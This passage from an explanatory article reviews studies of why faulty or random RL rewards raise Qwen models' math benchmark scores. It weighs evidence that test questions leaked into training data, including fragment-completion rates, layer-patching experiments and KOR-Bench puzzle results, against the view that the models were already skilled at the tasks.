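*Reasoning or Memorization?* proposes the simpler explanation that Qwen has an advantage because its training data contained the test. To check this, the researchers cut off each benchmark question partway and had the model continue it, using greedy decoding and no template. They counted how often the continuation exactly matched the missing text.

One question from MATH-500 begins "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". Given only that fragment, Qwen2.5-7B continued with the real ending, "it true that 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power?", and then solved the problem. Mathematical skill would not help a model guess the number 2²⁴ from the fragment. Llama 3.1-8B, given the same fragment, made up a different question about divisors.

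These are the shares of questions that each model completed exactly from the first 60% of the text:

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 33.7% | 0.0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0.0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Minerva Math | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

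When Qwen2.5-Math-7B was given the first 60% of each MATH-500 question, its continuation contained the correct answer 53.6% of the time, compared with 2.4% for Llama. On LiveMathBench, a newer set of questions, the figures were 2.0% and 1.0%.

This is strong evidence that Qwen's training data included much of MATH-500. The results at 80% are harder to interpret, because the end of a question is sometimes easy to guess. Llama completed 17.8% of MATH-500 questions at that length, and even 10.0% of AIME 2025 questions, which it can't have seen.

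A model's ability to complete a partial question is stronger evidence about what it was trained on than a list of declared training sources. Chen and colleagues conclude that their random-reward training data is uncontaminated because none of the datasets they used appear among the sources listed for Qwen2.5-Math. That may be right about the questions they trained on, but it doesn't remove the leak in the test questions.

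However, knowing a question doesn't prove that the model solves it by recall, or that faulty rewards raise the score by improving recall. The order of the models fits the leak explanation: Qwen2.5-Math-7B completes the most questions and gained the most from incorrect labels, Qwen2.5-7B comes second in both, and Llama comes last. The explanation based on skill fits nearly as well, because the models' starting scores on MATH-500 have almost the same order.

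The results on the two years of AIME are ambiguous in the same way. In Shao and colleagues' runs, faulty rewards helped Qwen2.5-Math-7B much less on the 2025 questions than on the earlier ones, which fits the completion rates. But Xin and colleagues' format-only run improved on AIME 2025, where there was apparently nothing to recall.

### A test made of new arithmetic

If leaked questions cause the gains, faulty rewards should stop working on questions that no model has seen. *Reasoning or Memorization?* therefore introduced RandomCalculation, a set of computer-generated arithmetic problems. Each problem is an expression with 1 to 20 steps, built from whole numbers from 0 to 100 and fractions, squares and cubes made from them. There are 1,000 problems of each length.

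The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on problems with 5 and 10 steps, using 700 for training and 300 for testing at each length. Many of the answers are long decimals, so a reward for exact matches would almost never be given. For the correct reward, they gave partial credit instead. With a model answer a, a true answer b and a tiny constant ε to avoid dividing by zero, it is

$$r = 1 - 0.5\,\min(|a-b|,\,1) - 0.5\,\min\!\left(\frac{|a-b|}{|b|+\epsilon},\,1\right)$$

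For example, one 5-step problem has the answer 8586.00036544592. A response of 8586 earns almost 1. A response of 8600 earns about 0.5 because its absolute error is large but its relative error is tiny.

The results on the test problems were these:

| Reward | Effect on Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|
| Correct, with partial credit | Steady improvement, to a higher level than the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model |
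| Random | Unstable, with no reliable gain |
| The model's common wrong answer | Little change, or small and unstable gains |
| Inverted | Rapid collapse |

The small gains from faulty rewards faded between the 5-step and 10-step problems. The researchers attribute these gains to the model learning the output format, but this is an interpretation, since they did not test a format-only reward. Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct also improved with correct rewards, though not beyond its best-of-16 score, and it got worse with faulty ones.

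They conclude that leaked data, not mathematical skill, explains the gains on MATH-500. Leaked data is a plausible explanation, but the experiment can't rule out skill. With a chat template, the untrained Qwen models become less accurate as the number of steps rises, so they are bad at long calculations and also haven't seen them before. Either fact could explain why faulty rewards failed.

The incorrect-label reward may also have rewarded few responses. On a word problem, a common mistake often leads many responses to the same wrong answer. On a 10-step calculation with a long decimal answer, mistakes could produce many different numbers, and few responses would then match any one label. A failure under those conditions is weaker evidence about incorrect labels on ordinary maths questions.

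As further evidence, the researchers used ROUGE-L to compare the model's responses before and after training. ROUGE-L measures how much text two passages share in the same order, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Training reward | MATH-500 | 5-step problems | 10-step problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.555 | 0.225 | 0.193 |
| Random | 0.601 | 0.247 | 0.251 |
| Common wrong answer | 0.563 | 0.251 | 0.279 |

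They take the high similarity on MATH-500 as a sign that the model is retrieving memorised text. A model could also write similar solutions to a familiar kind of problem without remembering that particular problem. On MATH-500, incorrect labels changed the responses about as much as correct ones did (0.563 against 0.555), so there is little reason to think that only incorrect labels led to recall.

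In their account, recall produces the gain partly through format. They argue that the untrained model already assigns a high probability to the correct answers on MATH-500 but a low probability to the expected answer format, so random rewards raise the score by fixing the format. If so, the leak and scaffolding explain different parts of the same gain, since the answers come from the leak but are only counted once they are in the expected format.

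### Looking for recall inside the network

*Spurious Rewards Paradox*, released in January 2026 and accepted at ICML, looks for memorised answers inside the network. It compares Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a version trained on faulty rewards. It classes a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before this training and right afterwards, and as stable if the model got it right both times.

The researchers first measured perplexity, which is low when a text is predictable to a model. As one model trained on incorrect labels, the correct answers to MATH-500 questions became more predictable to it, while the full text became less so. In Llama and OLMo, both became less predictable. The researchers interpreted this difference as a sign that the first model had learned a shortcut from question to answer.

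Then they used several methods to find where in the network the shortcut might be:

- **Patching.** They copied internal activity from the trained model into the untrained one, layer by layer, and checked how much of the accuracy came back. Copying the feed-forward blocks, where models are thought to store facts, worked better than copying the attention heads. Recovery stayed high up to layer 20 and dropped sharply at layer 21.
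- **Reading intermediate layers.** The logit lens converts a middle layer's activity into a prediction of the next token. For a question whose answer is 4, an early signal appeared at layer 19, and layer 23 pushed strongly towards "4". In a failed attempt that ended in "3", the later layers still pushed towards "4", but the signal at layer 19 was weaker.
- **Classification.** A simple classifier trained on each layer's activity separated leaked from stable questions best at layer 20.

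They therefore propose that layers 18 to 20 trigger recall of a stored answer and that later layers adapt to that signal.

#### Changing the layers

To test the proposal, they put the original weights back into parts of the trained model. These are the scores on the questions they classed as leaked:

| Version of the model | MATH-500 | Minerva Math |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 78% | 50% |
| Trained on faulty rewards | 98% | 88% |
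| Trained, layers 18–20 restored | 86% | 72% |
| Trained, layers 21–22 restored | 92% | 78% |

Restoring layers 18 to 20 removed 12 of the 20 points that training had added on MATH-500 and barely changed scores on stable questions. This is good evidence that these layers matter for the gain, but weaker evidence that they store or trigger memorised answers, since they could also help select an answer format or carry out a calculation.

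In the opposite test, the researchers kept the trained weights only in layers 18 to 22 and restored the original weights everywhere else. This model scored 46% on Minerva Math, slightly below the untrained model's 50%. So the proposed circuit doesn't reproduce the gain by itself, and mixing layers from two models may itself lower accuracy.

Another experiment weakened 50 neurons in layer 19, but only for questions that the classifier at that layer flagged. The classifier flagged 79 of the 128 MATH-500 questions whose answers had gone from wrong to right, and the intervention made the model lose 19 correct answers. The classifier flagged no questions in AIME 2025 or LiveMathBench, so the scores on those tests did not change.

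This shows that the intervention is selective, but the unchanged scores are less informative than they look because the intervention altered nothing where nothing was flagged. The model still answered 109 of the 128 newly solved questions correctly, so only 15% of these new successes depended on the weakened neurons. A broader intervention might have removed more.

#### What counts as a leaked question

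The main weakness is the definition of a leaked question. A model can go from wrong to right on a question it has never seen before because it stops rambling, changes to a better style of reasoning, boxes its answer or is right by chance.

In the table above, the untrained model scored 78% on the leaked MATH-500 questions, but it would have scored 0% if it had really failed all of them before training. The trained version of the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got only 39.5% of its 38 leaked questions right, when by definition it should have gotten 100%. The scoring conditions or the random samples must have differed between selecting the questions and testing the models. The untrained model may therefore have already been able to answer many of the questions under slightly different conditions.

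The choice of tests raises a similar doubt. The researchers studied contamination on MATH-500 and Minerva Math because faulty rewards changed those scores most. But *Reasoning or Memorization?* found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, when given the first 60% of each Minerva Math question, could complete only 0.4% of them. Large gains on a test the model can't recite count against the explanation that the test leaked into its training data, unless the model remembers the answers but not the wording of the questions. Treating such gains as evidence of a leak assumes what the study set out to show.

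The trained model also improved slightly on LiveMathBench, the clean comparison. It improved on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random. The researchers attribute this to format and to abilities the model already had, so they accept that some of the effect doesn't depend on recall.

Incorrect labels also considerably raised the scores of Qwen3-8B, a newer model from 2025, which could complete benchmark questions from fragments. But training changed its recall less than that of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and the patching test didn't show the same pattern in the middle layers, so the evidence for the proposed circuit is mixed. All of these models are small by 2026 standards, and the results may not carry over to larger ones.

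### Strong at the task, with or without a leak

*Mirage or Method?* tests the other explanation, that faulty rewards work when a model is already good at the task. The researchers call this model-task alignment and measure it by pass@k before training. They also repeat the fragment test to look for a task that the models are good at but haven't seen.

They found two in KOR-Bench, a set of puzzles designed to depend little on prior knowledge: its Operation and Counterfactual sections. In their reported results for Operation, neither Qwen2.5-7B nor Llama 3.1-8B could complete a single question exactly, even when given its first 80%. For the puzzle experiments, they trained the models on SynLogic, a separate collection of logic puzzles.

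| Model and test | Classed as | Before | Correct | Format | Incorrect label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, Operation | Strong | 27.2% | 82.4% | 37.2% | 60.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Counterfactual | Strong | 17.2% | 79.6% | 21.6% | 12.8% |
| Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct, Operation | Strong | 60.4% | 76.0% | 68.8% | 70.0% |
| Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct, Counterfactual | Strong | 86.4% | 88.8% | 85.6% | 83.2% |
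| Qwen2.5-7B, BBH | Weak | 45.2% | 62.7% | 44.4% | 30.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SynLogic | Weak | 1.5% | 42.6% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct, SynLogic | Weak | 0.8% | 21.0% | 0.8% | 0.8% |

(BBH is a collection of multi-step reasoning tasks.)

The Operation results are the best evidence that the effect can occur without leaked questions. Incorrect labels raised Qwen's score by 33.6 points, 61% of the gain from correct rewards. Faulty rewards had harmed Llama in mathematics, but on Operation it gained 8.4 points from the format reward and 9.6 from incorrect labels, more than half of its gain from correct rewards.

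The models made these gains after training on a different set of puzzles, so they can't have learned the test answers from the incorrect labels. Llama also gained 8.8 points with random rewards, almost the same as with the other two. Three such different rewards probably had nearly equal effects because of something they share, perhaps better output habits.

The Counterfactual results fit the explanation less well. Incorrect labels lowered both models' scores, and the format reward helped Qwen by 4.4 points but not Llama. Among the faulty rewards, only random rewards helped Llama, by 0.8 points. The scores move in steps of 0.4 points, which implies 250 questions, so that gain is two questions. Llama was already at 86.4%, which left little room to improve, but Qwen had plenty of room and still lost 4.4 points with incorrect labels. The evidence that a model's strength can explain the gains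 without a leak therefore comes mostly from one section of one benchmark.

Ordinary scores also make it hard to tell which tasks count as strong or weak for a model. Qwen2.5-7B started at 45.2% on BBH, well above its starting scores on Operation and Counterfactual, yet BBH counts as weak because the classification uses many attempts instead of one. Mathematics counts as weak for Llama, but the model gained 8.7 points on MATH-500 when the researchers trained it on the test questions with its own majority answers as labels. Measuring strength on a scale and comparing it with the size of the gain on each task would test the idea better than using two categories.

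On the tasks classed as weak, correct rewards still improved performance, but format-only and incorrect-label rewards mostly didn't. On SynLogic, Qwen rose from 1.5% to 42.6% with correct rewards and gained nothing from the other two. Better formatting can't produce correct answers to problems the model can't solve.

### Separating a leak from skill

The existing experiments cover only three of the four combinations that matter:

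| | The model is strong at the task | The model is weak at the task |
|---|---|---|
| **Questions leaked** | Qwen on MATH-500: clear gains | Not tested in these studies |
| **Questions new** | Operation: gains. Counterfactual: mixed | Long arithmetic and SynLogic: little or no gain from incorrect labels |

The cleanest experiment would leak answers on purpose. Researchers could write new questions, measure an open model's pass@k on them, and divide them into two halves of equal difficulty. They would add one half, with answers, to the model's pre-training text, then train the model on unrelated questions with format or incorrect-label rewards. If leaked answers cause the gain, the score should rise mainly on the half that the model has seen. If prior skill is enough, both halves should improve wherever pass@k was already high. Including some questions that the model couldn't solve before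 the leak would cover the missing case of leaked answers without prior skill.

An easier version of this test could use existing models. When given the first 60% of each MATH-500 question, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed about 273 of the 500 and failed to complete about 227. Researchers could compare the gains on these two groups, after accounting for differences in difficulty. They could also change the numbers in each question and count how often the model gives the answer to the original question, before and after training. A model that relies on recall would often do so.

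Developers could also train a model with a faulty reward to check for leaked test questions, but the results so far suggest this check may be unreliable. Llama gained 8 to 10 points on Operation without being able to recite any of it, so scores can rise without a leak. The check can also miss a leak. Alibaba's instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B barely improved with faulty rewards, although its base model could recite more than half of the test.
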